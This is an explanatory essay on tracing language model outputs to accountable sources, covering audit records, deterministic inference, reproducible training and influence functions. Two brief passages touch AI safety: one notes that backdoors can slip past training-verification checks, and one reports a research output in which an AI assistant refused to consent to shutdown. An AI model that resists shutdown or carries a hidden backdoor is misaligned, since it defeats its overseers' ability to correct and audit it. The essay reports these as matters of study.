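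Whether a limitation is structural also depends on how the class of systems is defined. Unintelligibility cannot be structural for networks trained by gradient descent, because that class includes Søgaard's small, intelligible models, but it may be structural for very large networks. Whether outputs lack a link to evidence depends even more on what counts as the system. A developer can add a program that looks up each cited rule in the lending code and blocks any that does not exist. The trained network's outputs would still have no built-in link to evidence, but those of the whole product, which is what the bank's customer uses, would have one.

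## The argument that training leaves no decision to trace

Kelly thinks documentation cannot help because language models are not designed the way earlier systems were. Before large-scale machine learning, Kelly argues, people designed every computational system by writing requirements, choosing algorithms and defining data structures. If the system did something unexpected, engineers could search the specification for the decision, assumption or overlooked case behind it. The developers of a language model have no such specification for the structures that form during training. Kelly writes that induction heads and similar discoveries "were not put there" but "arrived."

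Kelly does not number his premises, but the argument seems to run as follows:

1. A designed system's internal organisation came from people's decisions, which someone could in principle recover.
2. A language model's internal organisation came from optimisation, and nobody specified it.
3. People can trace an output to an accountable source only if the organisation that produced it encodes somebody's decisions.
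4. Records can preserve only the decisions that people made.
5. Therefore no record, however complete, would let anyone trace a language model's outputs to an accountable source.

Kelly does not state the claim about records, but he needs it to get from a missing decision to his remark about documentation and audit trails. The conclusion would follow without the claim about designed systems. That claim matters because it suggests that real systems can meet Kelly's standard. If ordinary software also failed to meet it, untraceability would not be a defect specific to language models.

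Kelly concedes that people design the architectures and that the mechanisms can be partly traced, but neither concession weakens this argument. He cites a study of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, that identified 26 attention heads (components that carry information between positions in a text) that the model uses to identify who is receiving something in a sentence about two people. When the researchers disabled these heads, the model lost the ability. Kelly can accept any number of such findings, because even a fully explained mechanism would not be something anyone had decided on.

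### Unintended behaviour in designed software

Ordinary software also does many things that nobody intended. Kroll observes that software products have far more defects than other engineered goods, and that large software projects are more likely to miss their objectives or produce nothing. Kelly stresses that someone could still find the decisions behind that unintended behavior.

Suppose the bank's affordability calculator estimates yearly income in two steps. One programmer wrote the first step, which adds up the last three monthly payslips and multiplies by four, so that the figure would reflect recent pay. Another programmer later wrote the second step, which adds the annual bonus, so that the bank would not overlook it. A customer earns £3,000 a month and received a £6,000 bonus in March. In April his last three payslips, which include the bonus, total £15,000. The calculator multiplies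 this by four and adds the bonus again, giving £66,000. He actually earns £42,000 a year, but the calculator has counted his bonus five times.

Nobody decided to count a bonus five times, but an investigator can still find both instructions, learn what each was for and see that nobody checked whether they overlapped. She cannot trace the parameters behind rule 7.4 in this way.

Even with every decision on file, people may be unable to work out what a designed system will do. Kroll points to mathematical limits on the analysis of software, since no general method can determine, for every program, whether it will ever behave in a given way. Specifications are also less stable than Kelly's account suggests. Most software teams now work iteratively, revising the requirements as they revise the program. Some developers write the tests first and treat them as the specification, then adjust the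 code until it passes. This somewhat resembles training, although a programmer still writes each change for a reason. That may not be true when the programmer pastes in code from a language model without reading it.

Kelly's contrast between designed and trained systems therefore holds better for their parts than for their behaviour. Both behave in ways that no one chose, but someone usually chose the parts of a designed system.

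### How far developers' decisions reach inside a model

People have long used formulas whose numbers nobody picked, so the claim that nobody specified a language model's organisation needs some care. A conventional credit score might multiply an applicant's income by 0.37, a figure that a program estimated from past loans. An analyst still decided that this number would represent the weight of income. Kelly's wording allows for this, because he writes that no one set a language model's parameters by "any human decision about what those parameters should represent". He could therefore accept that the credit score is traceable.

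A more serious problem is that he describes the parameters as the result of minimising prediction error, which is accurate for pretraining but leaves out the instruction tuning and preference alignment that follow. Some developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, publish documents on how their models should behave. Developers can use such documents to write training examples or grade a model's answers. The developer of the bank's model may well have decided that it should never invent a source. If so, the made-up rule violates a requirement, much as a bug does, and the investigator can find out who set the requirement and how they tried to enforce it.

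A toy model shows how far such a decision reaches. It scores draft answers by this formula:

score = a × (the cited rule exists) + b × (the answer sounds official)

Each bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false. Developers want good answers to score 1 and bad answers to score 0. In the training examples, the good answers cite real rules and sound official, and the bad answers do neither. Any a and b that add up to 1 fit these examples perfectly. Gradient descent changes a and b by the same amount at every step because the two properties always occur together, so their final values depend on their starting values.

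| Starting values | Values after training | Score for a good training example | Score for an official-sounding answer with an invented rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0, b = 0 | a = 0.5, b = 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| a = 0.6, b = 0 | a = 0.8, b = 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |

Both models do what the developers asked for on the training examples. Nobody decided how each model would treat an invented rule; that depends on the starting values. If the developers add examples of official-sounding answers with invented rules and give them a target of 0, only a = 1 and b = 0 will fit, and the developers will have decided how the model treats such answers.

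More varied examples therefore let developers settle more of a model's behaviour. But the examples work by ruling out results the developers do not want, and in a network with billions of parameters, a vast number of internal arrangements could fit the same examples. The toy model also overstates the developers' control, because its formula already has a labelled place for whether the rule exists. In a language model, they would have to hope that training produced something equivalent.

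Developers can also foresee some internal structures without specifying them. Researchers have found induction heads in many models, so anyone who trains a new transformer can expect them to form. Kelly himself reports that researchers have also intervened directly, changing a model's outputs by artificially activating its internal features. If a developer found a feature involved in making up citations and weakened it before release, that part of the model would reflect the developer's decision. So "specified by nobody" describes how developers generally build these models now, and future methods could make it less true. Better records alone could not do so, because developers would have to change the model itself.

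### Kroll's alternative: the judgement that a system is fit for a purpose

Even if nobody specified a model's organisation, Kelly's conclusion follows only if an accountable source must be a decision encoded in that organisation. Kroll makes the main argument against this requirement in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*. He argues that people's reasons for judging a system fit for its purpose already amount to an understanding of it, whatever anyone knows about its mechanism. He also argues that responsibility depends on how people use a tool, so calling the tool itself inscrutable is a "category error".

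Kroll proposes that outsiders ask who set the requirements and how, which alternatives the developers rejected and why, and how anyone knows that the finished system meets the requirements. Engineers in safety-critical fields already answer such questions in an assurance case, a document meant to convince a sceptical expert that a system works as intended.

A model can predict well without being fit in this sense. Kroll imagines a credit model that learns to rate borrowers by the quality of their clothes, which may well correlate with income. He thinks reviewers should reject it because good clothes do not make anyone creditworthy and a model that relies on them is easy to manipulate. Gradient descent found the correlation, but people decide whether to accept a model that uses it.

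If Kroll is right, the accountable source of rule 7.4 is the officer who approved the assistant for mortgage guidance, even though nothing inside the model encodes that officer's decisions. The investigator should then ask the officer why they thought the assistant was good enough.

The obvious reply is that the officer may have had no good grounds, and Kroll's own paper supplies much of the evidence for this. He claims only that efforts to choose the right tool exist "at least at an informal level", which could mean no more than a conversation. He acknowledges that people sometimes apply machine learning to data without considering what the results should capture, and that poorly documented development is "remarkably common" even for systems that significantly affect people. His answer is that deploying inadequate technology is malpractice. But he also says that hardly anyone has explored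 what counts as sufficiently responsible behaviour, and malpractice is hard to prove without such a standard.

How much the reply matters depends on what the customer wants. If he wants compensation, a careless approval helps him at least as much as a careful one. But if he wants to know why he should have believed the advice, the person he has found can't give him a reason.

A careful approval has limits too. Suppose the bank tested the assistant on 300 realistic mortgage questions and it never invented a rule. By the usual statistical standard, this result rules out error rates above about 1 per cent. If the assistant handles 50,000 such questions a year, it could still invent about 500 rules a year. The officer could reasonably decide that the assistant as a whole was good enough, but could not conclude from the tests that the sentence citing rule 7.4 was correct. Approving the whole system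 therefore makes someone answerable for the output but gives no reason for its content. Kroll has shown that an accountable source need not be a decision inside the model, but not that the person who approved the model can justify each thing it produces.

### What records of tests and failures add

Organisations record test results, complaints, corrections and outcomes as well as decisions, so the premise that records preserve only decisions is false if taken literally. An investigator can learn a great deal from these other records about a system that nobody fully understands.

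Cofone, in *The Black Box is Usually a Choice*, gives the example of nH Predict, an AI tool that a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth used to predict how long elderly patients would need care after leaving hospital. The tool is not a chatbot, but the problem is similar. Reporters found that managers had told staff to keep rehabilitation stays within 1 per cent of the tool's predictions. According to a Senate investigation, the company's denial rate for such care more than doubled after it began using the tool. A lawsuit alleges that about nine in ten appealed denials were reversed, though fewer than one patient in 500 appealed. In March 2026 a federal court ordered the company to hand over internal policies, training materials and other documents. Nobody had to know how the tool computed its predictions to arrive at any of these figures.

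Cofone concludes that the tool was producing errors at scale. The appeal figures alone don't fully support this, because patients with the strongest cases may have been the most likely to appeal. At those rates, 10,000 denials would lead to fewer than 20 appeals and about 18 reversals, leaving nearly all the denials unexamined. But combined with the rise in denials, the appeal figures, which the company had on file, were a good reason to investigate years earlier.

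Measuring outcomes can also uncover a pattern that no one would find by reading developers' decisions. Kroll discusses COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether an arrested person will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica found that among people who were not re-arrested, COMPAS rated black arrestees high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Kroll explains that this followed mathematically from a difference in arrest rates and a design requirement that a given score should mean the same risk for everyone. The invented figures below illustrate this.

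| | Group A (1,000 people) | Group B (1,000 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Rated high-risk | 750, of whom 450 are re-arrested | 250, of whom 150 are re-arrested |
| Rated low-risk | 250, of whom 50 are re-arrested | 750, of whom 150 are re-arrested |
| Re-arrest rate among those rated high-risk | 60% | 60% |
| Re-arrest rate among those rated low-risk | 20% | 20% |
| Share of people not re-arrested whom the tool had rated high-risk | 300 of 500, or 60% | 100 of 700, or 14% |

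The developers' files might record the decision to give scores the same meaning in both groups, but they may not record any decision to make the mistakes in the last row so unequal. Journalists found that inequality by counting the outcomes.

Test records can reveal a traceable decision even where training left none. Suppose the bank had found six invented rules in 300 test answers, and the officer approved the assistant anyway. The officer would have decided to tolerate invented rules in about 2 per cent of answers, even though nobody decided that the assistant should cite rule 7.4. The investigator could trace the customer's complaint to that approval and ask the officer to defend it. This works only for failures that somebody has noticed, so it depends on how thoroughly the bank tests.

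Kelly can replace the literal premise with a narrower one, that no record can contain a decision nobody made. But this premise supports a conclusion only about the decisions that training leaves out, not about those people make after seeing how the model behaves.

### Whether human reasoners are traceable

Nobody designed the human brain, so Kelly's comparison with human reasoners must depend on how people's claims relate to the evidence or reasoning behind them.

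Psychologists have found that people are often wrong about this relationship in their own case. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a consumer survey in which 52 passers-by chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when the interviewers asked for reasons, and nearly everyone denied that it had made a difference when asked directly.

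In another of their studies, 81 students memorised pairs of words and later named the first example of a category that came to mind. Pairs such as "ocean–moon" made students more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. On average, the pairs raised the frequency of the expected answers from 10 to 20 per cent. Nearly all the students remembered the pairs, but they almost never mentioned the pairs when asked to explain their answers. They said instead that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

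Nisbett and Wilson propose that people explain their behaviour by asking themselves what would plausibly have caused it, rather than by observing their own thinking. In one experiment, students who read an extract from a novel said that a particular passage had increased its emotional impact, but students who read the extract without that passage were just as moved. The second group predicted that the passage would have almost exactly the effect the first group reported, so both groups seem to have relied on the same general idea of what moves readers. On this account, people's explanations are right only when the real cause happens to be plausible.

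Nisbett and Wilson's evidence is narrower than its reputation suggests. They admit that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, though they add that their own predictions about what would influence people were no better. They also accept that some participants may have denied an influence to avoid looking foolish, or may have been right that something else mattered more. Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, call Nisbett and Wilson's review of earlier research selective and argue that participants may have been responding to what the experimenters seemed to want. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the stocking study tests whether people know the causes of a decision, whereas introspection is about the process of deciding. A shopper may know that she compared the fabric and settled on the last pair without knowing why that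 pair appealed to her.

The adviser's sincere account is weak evidence of what caused the recommendation. It is better evidence of which considerations the adviser had in mind, and the investigator can check those considerations against the lending code.

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that critics judge algorithms by a double standard, because human transparency is limited too. People justify decisions by citing beliefs and goals, and nobody expects a loan officer to describe her neural activity. Zerilli and colleagues think explanations of algorithmic decisions should take a similar form instead of describing the system's "architectural innards". The psychologist Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, whose work Young (2022) reported for the British Psychological Society, suggest that the double standard persists because people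 wrongly believe they understand how other people decide.

Hill's *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* reduces the argument to two premises. The first is that opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers. The second is that, if they are, it is a mistake to worry that they should be more transparent. Opponents can reject either premise. Günther and Kasirzadeh's *Algorithmic and human decision making*, for example, argues that some situations justify a higher standard for algorithms than for people. Even if the argument succeeds, it only weakens Kelly's contrast, because human reasoners may be harder to trace than he assumes. It does not help anyone trace a language model's output.

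A better defence of the contrast is that people can be held to the reasons they give. Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, argues that giving a reason is partly a commitment. If a recruiter says she rejected an applicant for lack of experience, and then hires someone with less, her colleagues will accuse her of inconsistency. Knowing this, she has an incentive to make her later decisions fit the reason she gave, even if it was not why she rejected the first applicant.

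Peters supports this with experiments on "choice blindness". Researchers asked people to pick the more attractive of two faces, secretly swapped the photographs and asked them to justify the choice. Most did not notice and gave reasons for preferring a face they had rejected. In a follow-up, people who chose again between the same photographs tended to pick the face they had defended. In a similar experiment on political opinions, people whose answers the researchers had secretly reversed still held the new opinion a week later, especially if they had given reasons for it.

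These experiments support Peters on future behaviour, but they also confirm that people can be badly wrong about why they made past choices. The reasons participants gave became a better guide to their later choices, but were never the reasons for their original ones. Peters also acknowledges that weakness of will can stop people from acting on the reasons they give, and that he knows of no study comparing how well human and AI explanations predict behaviour. His defence therefore makes the adviser someone others can question and hold to her answers, without making her decision traceable to its causes. Being answerable in this way is closer to what Kelly means by accountability than tracing the decision would be.

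It is less clear now than in 2022 that this separates people from language models. Peters had in mind a separate program that produces simplified explanations of another system's decisions and cannot change them. A chatbot produces both the advice and the explanation. If the customer asks why it cited rule 7.4, its answer becomes part of the text it continues from, so the answer can affect the rest of the conversation. But the model's parameters stay the same, and unless the service saves the exchange, the next customer's conversation starts without it. The chatbot could promise never to cite an unverified rule again and then cite one an hour later, without the risk of embarrassment or dismissal that a human employee would face.

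The bank can ensure that such a promise is kept by changing the system prompt, adding a check or withdrawing the assistant. The bank has then made the commitment, and others can hold it to that. Peters notes a related point by the philosopher Jocelyn Maclure, that courts and other institutions surround human decisions with rules and checks that compensate for individual weaknesses. An institution can put checks around a language model as well, but it cannot at present give the model a stake in keeping its word, as the adviser has.

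### What survives

Kelly's argument succeeds for one kind of tracing. If the investigator wants to know who decided that the model should connect regulatory language with a made-up rule number, she could not find a name even in a complete record. The record would contain the data, the updates, the labellers' comparisons and the approval, but none of these would be a decision to make that connection. By the complete-record test, the limitation is structural for the parts of a model's organisation that nobody specified.

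The argument does not show that outputs lack an accountable source in the ordinary sense of someone who must answer for them. Kelly could reach that conclusion only by assuming that if no one made a decision about the model's parts, no one is answerable for its outputs, and the officer who approved the assistant is a counterexample. Nor does the argument show that an output cannot have a checkable link to evidence. Kelly bases that conclusion on a separate claim, that compressing text into parameters destroys the connection between a statement and its source.

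The bank is still answerable for the assistant, but it has not vouched for the sentence that cited rule 7.4. It could close this gap by having a qualified adviser check and sign each recommendation, without retraining the model or learning anything about its circuits. It would then have to pay for the advisers that the assistant may have been meant to replace.

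## Recording and re-running a model's whole history

If complete records allow any kind of tracing, they should make it possible to trace an output to the run that produced it. The investigator of the mortgage complaint wants to load the same model, give it the same text and get rule 7.4 again. The customer's lawyer might also ask for proof that the model came from the training its developer describes. Both are asking for an exact re-run, and the table lists what that requires.

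| | To re-run an answer | To re-run the training |
|---|---|---|
| Starting values | The model's parameters | The parameter values before the first update |
| Text | System prompt, conversation and any documents the assistant looked up | Every training document, in order of use |
| Settings | Temperature and other sampling settings | Learning rates, batch sizes and the rest of the recipe |
| Random numbers | The seed for drawing tokens | The seeds for the starting values and for shuffling the data |
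| Software | The serving program, its version and its options | The training code and every library it calls |
| Hardware | The chips, and how the server grouped requests | The chips, and how the developers divided the work among them |
| Saved states | Usually none | Checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), so that outsiders can repeat part of the run |

Random draws are easy to reproduce, though the model's arithmetic is harder. Computers usually generate "random" numbers by a fixed calculation from a starting number, the seed, so anyone with the seed and the program can generate them again. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a widely used program for running language models, lets users attach a seed to each request. In its deterministic mode, the same text and seed give the same tokens at any temperature.

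### Why answers vary at temperature zero

Computers store a model's numbers in a floating-point format, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4, which total exactly 101.2. If it adds them from left to right, it rounds 100.4 to 100, loses the other two numbers in the same way, and ends with 100. If it adds them in pairs, it gets 100 from one pair and 0.8 from the other, and rounds their sum of 100.8 to 101.

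Real chips keep more digits, but they also add far longer lists of numbers, and the order of addition can depend on how busy the server is. Servers save time by processing several customers' requests together in a batch. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains how the number of requests affects the order on the graphics processors (GPUs) that run most language models. If a request is alone, the GPU may split each sum between several processing units so that none is idle, which is like adding in pairs. If there are enough requests to keep every unit busy, each unit adds up a whole sum from start to finish. A customer's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service.

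At temperature zero, the program always picks the most probable token, so there is no random draw. A rounding difference usually doesn't affect the choice, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, it can change which one the program picks, and therefore the rest of the answer.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, measured how often this happens. Researchers asked Qwen3-235B, a large Chinese open-weight model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, with 1,000 tokens per answer. They got 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other eight as "New York City". When the researchers replaced the relevant GPU routines with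 "batch-invariant" versions, which add numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch, all 1,000 answers were identical.

In *Indeterminism in Large Language Models*, Karelin, Nakajima and colleagues treat variation in the models' outputs as intrinsic. They attribute it to rounding combined with the arbitrary order in which parallel processors finish their work, and they doubt that complete determinism is practical for the most advanced models. But Thinking Machines Lab points out that a GPU normally gives the same result when it repeats the same matrix multiplication on the same data. The load on the server is what varies, and engineers can record it or stop it from affecting the output.

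That explanation doesn't cover every machine. *Recency Is the Wrong Axis* (2026) reports that on one type of Nvidia hardware, an immediate repeat of the same computation matched bit for bit at only 30 per cent of text positions. The researchers traced the problem to one component of Nvidia's software. Switching it off made every position match without slowing the model, so this cause was also contingent.

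### What repeatable answers cost

Fixing the order of additions stops the GPU from using the fastest method for each batch. In Thinking Machines Lab's speed test on a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds normally and 42 seconds with the improved deterministic version. LMSYS reduced the average slowdown to about 34 per cent, but still recommended deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. The slowdown can be much larger on a busy server. *LLM-42* (2026) found that if one of eleven simultaneous requests needed a repeatable answer, the whole batch had to use the slower routines and throughput fell by 56 per cent.

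Zhao and colleagues found a faster method. Their system processes each customer's prompt alone, then adds dummy entries to the batch of answers in progress to keep its size constant. The GPU therefore always divides the work in the same way, so it can use most of its usual fast routines. In one test, a step that normally took 19.4 milliseconds took 88.4 with batch-invariant routines and 32.6 with this method. The outputs were identical in all their tests, which included the very large models Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3. This is strong evidence that large models can be made repeatable, although the guarantee holds only while the hardware and software stay the same.

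But a setting labelled "deterministic" may not guarantee repeatable results. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested the deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM, another popular serving program. Most configurations passed every test on one Llama model, but on Google's Gemma3-4B all of them failed some tests of every kind. In one vLLM configuration, changing only the batch altered the scores in 103 of 296 comparisons. They then built their own system and proved mathematically, given some assumptions about the underlying software, that its scores depend only on the text so far. It passed all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. They stress that a system can give repeatable results and still compute them incorrectly.

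The bank therefore has to prepare for a replay in advance. If it runs its assistant in an ordinary mode, an exact replay requires a log of at least the number and lengths of the other requests in every batch, and few companies would think to keep one. If it uses a reliable deterministic mode, the other requests don't affect the output.

The investigator often doesn't need an exact replay. If the log contains the assistant's answer, she can feed it back to the model one token at a time and see what probability the model gives each token. Rounding barely affects these probabilities. In the case where only 30 per cent of positions matched exactly, the average difference between the two sets of probabilities was tiny. Exactness matters more when someone suspects that the log is false, because a bank that had edited the answer could otherwise blame the mismatch on rounding.

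### Re-running the training

Training is harder to repeat because each update starts from the previous one's result, so an early rounding difference can affect every later update. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), developers who control the random seeds and use deterministic settings can repeat a training run on the same platform and software release, but generally not on different chips or with a different release.

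The settings that make a training run repeatable have to be in place before it starts. In the fine-tuning experiments behind *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), fixing the seed did not make training exactly repeatable, but switching on the software's deterministic mode did, without slowing training at that small scale. The deterministic runs diverged from the ordinary ones within the first few steps, so switching the mode on later can't reproduce a run done without it. The team also logged each run's hardware and software automatically, but a complete hardware log can still be misleading, as one run used a board with 48 GB of memory that identified itself as the specified device.

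Fully open models such as Olmo 3, released with its data, code and checkpoints, supply most of the items in the table's training column. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) groups the Olmo models with the Swiss model Apertus, Marin and Pythia, whose developers publish the parameters, data and recipe. Someone with enough computing power could use these releases to train a similar model. But rounding would prevent them from getting exactly the same parameters, so they could not tell whether a small discrepancy came from the hardware or from something the developer had left out.

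Donaghy and colleagues at Gensyn, a company that builds tools for verifying machine learning, trained Open-1B to close this gap. The model has 1.61 billion parameters, and its pretraining took 80,957 updates on 400 billion tokens. Their software performs every addition in a fixed order on every supported chip, including CPUs and both Apple and Nvidia GPUs. Where chips differ, it follows the least capable one. For example, Apple's GPUs replace extremely small numbers with zero, so the software does the same on every chip.

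The order of the data also has to stay the same when the number of machines changes. Most training programs shuffle documents differently if developers add machines. Open-1B's program computes a single order for the whole collection from the seed (42) before dividing the work among machines. Anyone with the collection, the code and the seed can compute the same order, so nobody needs to store a list of hundreds of millions of documents.

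A complete record of training is far more practical if the run is exactly repeatable, because developers can save occasional checkpoints and recompute the rest instead of storing every parameter value after every update. The Gensyn team released a checkpoint for every 100 updates and a digest of the model's state after every update. When engineering problems forced them to restart the run several times, they used the digests to confirm that the repeated steps matched the originals.

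### Proving that a model came from its stated training

An outsider can use records like these to check a developer's claims. In Proof-of-Learning, a scheme that Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021, the developer saves checkpoints and records which data the model was trained on between them. A verifier repeats some of these stretches of training and accepts the record if the resulting parameters are close enough to the saved ones. The verifier has to allow small differences because different hardware rounds numbers differently, but this tolerance also leaves room for cheating. Donaghy and colleagues argue that such checks could miss a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a developer can plant with only a few training examples.

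Exact replay needs no tolerance. An auditor takes the model's state before an update, fetches the declared data, recomputes the update on a single machine and compares the digest of the result with the published one. A single wrong bit fails the check. The original training took 48 high-end GPUs almost 28 days. One machine would need years to repeat it all, so the team hopes that many volunteers will check different updates.

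How much this proves depends on how many updates people check. If the developer falsified one of the 80,957 updates, volunteers who checked 8,000 at random would have only about a 10 per cent chance of finding it. They would also be using Gensyn's arithmetic library, which the company describes as proprietary, so the audit isn't fully independent of the developer.

The team estimates that reproducible training costs about five times as much as ordinary optimised training. That estimate leaves out the digests, and with them included, the team's own throughput figures imply a factor of nearly seven. Partly because of this expense, the team used a tenth as much training text as a comparable Olmo 2 model, which scores higher on most of the benchmarks they report. Pretraining the smaller Olmo 3 model would take roughly 60 times as much computation as Open-1B, and the leading commercial models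 are probably much larger still. Nothing in the method seems to rule out a run of that size, but few developers would pay several times as much for one unless customers or regulators insisted.

The replay also starts partway through the model's history, because Gensyn took its text from public collections that other teams had already filtered, partly with programs that score the quality of web pages. A volunteer can confirm that Open-1B was trained on these collections, but can't tell why a given page was included in them. A backdoor in the published data would also pass every check, because the replay would reproduce it.

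Open-1B is also only a pretrained model, whereas the bank's assistant has been post-trained. Part of post-training is repeatable too, since LMSYS reports two reinforcement learning runs on Qwen3-8B with identical results. Human labellers won't reliably make the same judgements twice, but a replay needs only their recorded judgements.

### Recovering the prompt from a model's internal state

Suppose the bank had lost the customer's conversation but kept some of the model's internal numbers from it. Servers routinely hold such numbers in memory to speed up long conversations. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2026) shows that the investigator could probably recover the text. The paper proves that standard transformers are almost surely injective, meaning that different prompts lead to different hidden states, the lists of numbers that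 the model computes at each position in the text.

The proof compares two prompts, s and s′, by the squared distance between their final hidden states:

h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

Here θ stands for the model's parameters and r for the hidden state at the last token. The model combines smooth operations in a way that makes h either zero for all parameter values or zero only on a set with no volume, as a curve has no area. The researchers rule out the first case by constructing one set of parameters for which h is not zero. Randomly chosen starting parameters therefore have zero probability of making the two states equal, and the researchers show that gradient descent does not change this.

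The theorem assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so the researchers also compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts in several real models. They found no two prompts with the same final state. Their recovery method works from left to right, trying possible tokens at each position until one produces a hidden state that matches the saved one. It recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens from GPT-2 Small, taking an average of 28 seconds each.

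This is a strong result about the link between a prompt and a hidden state, but the customer has only the answer, which many different prompts could have produced. The theorem also doesn't help trace an output to its training data, because it compares prompts while holding the parameters fixed. Finding the training data would require working back from the parameters to the texts that shaped them, and as the one-parameter model showed, the final parameters may not contain enough information for that. Nikolaou and colleagues make the same distinction when they discuss a German regulator's view that a model's parameters are not personal data. They argue that hidden states should count as the user's text, but leave open whether the parameters are personal data.

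### What the investigator learns from a replay

By the complete-record test, the limits on tracing an output to its run are contingent. Engineers have made very large models give repeatable answers, and one team has made a small model's pretraining repeatable update by update. Elsewhere, the obstacles are cost, missing logs and developers' unwillingness to publish.

Exact replay also makes experiments more reliable. Suppose the investigator deletes the instruction to cite a rule, and rule 7.4 disappears from the output. On an ordinary server, a change in the batch could be responsible, but on a deterministic one the deletion must have made the difference, at least for this conversation and seed.

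A replay is no easier to understand than the original run. It can prove that this model produces rule 7.4 when given this text and these settings, but it does not explain why.

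## Tracing an output to the training data that influenced it

Replaying a model's training can confirm that the model came from its stated data, but it does not show which of the data led to rule 7.4. Data attribution is the attempt to identify that data. A training example influenced an output if training the same model without that example would have changed the output or its probability.

The one-parameter model is small enough that this can be checked by retraining it. It starts at w = 0, learns from examples A (x = 1, y = 1) and B (x = 2, y = 0), and predicts w for the input x = 1.

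| Order | Final w with both examples | Without B | Without A | Without either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | −0.5 | 0.5 (change of 1.0) | 0 (change of 0.5) | 0 (change of 0.5) |
| B, then A | 0.5 | 0.5 (no change) | 0 (change of −0.5) | 0 (change of −0.5) |

When A comes first, removing B changes the result by 1.0 and removing A changes it by 0.5, but removing both changes it by only 0.5, not 1.5. B moves w only because A has already moved it away from 0, so B has no separate contribution that could be added to A's. When B comes first, removing it changes nothing. The training program still processes B as usual, but w is already at 0, where B's loss is lowest. A list of the training data would include B in both cases, so no one could tell from the list whether B had any influence.

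Nobody can retrain a large language model once for every passage in its training data, so researchers try to estimate what retraining would show.

### Influence functions

Most of these estimates build on influence functions, a statistical technique that Koh and Liang brought to deep learning in 2017. Instead of removing an example, researchers calculate how the trained parameters would shift if the example counted very slightly more. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, use this formula:

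influence of z on f = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z; θ)

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| z | The training example |
| f | The quantity to explain, such as the logarithm of the probability of "rule 7.4" |
| θ | The trained parameters |
| ∇L(z; θ) | The slopes of the loss on z, which show how strongly the example pushes each parameter |
| H⁻¹ | The inverse of the Hessian, a table of how the slopes of the average training loss change as the parameters move. It converts the push into a shift, which is larger where the loss curves gently |
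| ∇f(θ)ᵀ | The sensitivity of f to each parameter, which turns the shift in parameters into a change in f |

The formula has a minus sign because training moves parameters against the slope. Dividing the result by the number of training examples gives the estimated effect of adding one more copy of z, and reversing the sign of that estimate gives the estimated effect of removing one.

Suppose the one-parameter model had 100 copies of A and 100 of B, and training continued until w settled at 0.2. The Hessian there is 2.5 and the slope of B's loss is 0.8, so removing one copy of B should raise w by about 0.8 ÷ (2.5 × 200), or 0.0016. The exact increase is 0.00161. But removing all 100 copies would raise w by 0.8, to 1, while 100 times the estimate for one copy is only 0.16. The estimated effect of removing one copy is small because the other 99 remain in the training data.

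The formula assumes that training has found a single lowest point of the loss. Grosse and colleagues explain that this assumption fails for large networks in two ways. Many different parameter settings may fit the data equally well, in which case H may have no inverse. Developers also usually stop training before the loss has settled, and the loss may then curve downwards in some directions. Researchers address both problems by modifying H, but the modified formula instead approximates what would happen if someone nudged the finished model towards the example while penalising changes to its parameters and its other predictions. Grosse and colleagues therefore expect their estimates to miss events such as the formation of a complex circuit during training. An investigator using this method might never find a passage that mattered because it helped a circuit form early on.

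### Passages that state a fact and passages that influence an answer

Grosse and colleagues estimated how much training passages influenced the outputs of four models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. In one test output, an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down. For the smallest model, the passages ranked most influential only shared words with the output, such as a news report about a government that had "no right to continue existing". For the largest, the top-ranked passage was a science-fiction scene in which a computer named Hal pleads with a ship's crew to stay.

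Influence was spread unevenly across many passages. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1 per cent of passages carried between 12 and 52 per cent of the total positive influence, depending on the output. In the largest model, few passages had an influence above 0.1. An influence of 0.1 means that an extra copy of the passage would make the output about 10 per cent more probable. If influences simply added up, raising the probability of an answer from one in a million to one in two would take about 130 passages with an influence of 0.1 each, or about 130,000 with an influence of 0.0001.

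These results are better evidence of general patterns than of what caused any particular output. The team searched only part of the training data and left post-training out of the calculation. They also checked their estimates against the modified question instead of retraining the model, which would have taken too much computation. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that influence functions performed poorly in most of their tests. They attribute this to approximation errors, unfinished training and the definition of influence functions itself, because a change in a model's parameters does not always produce a corresponding change in its behaviour.

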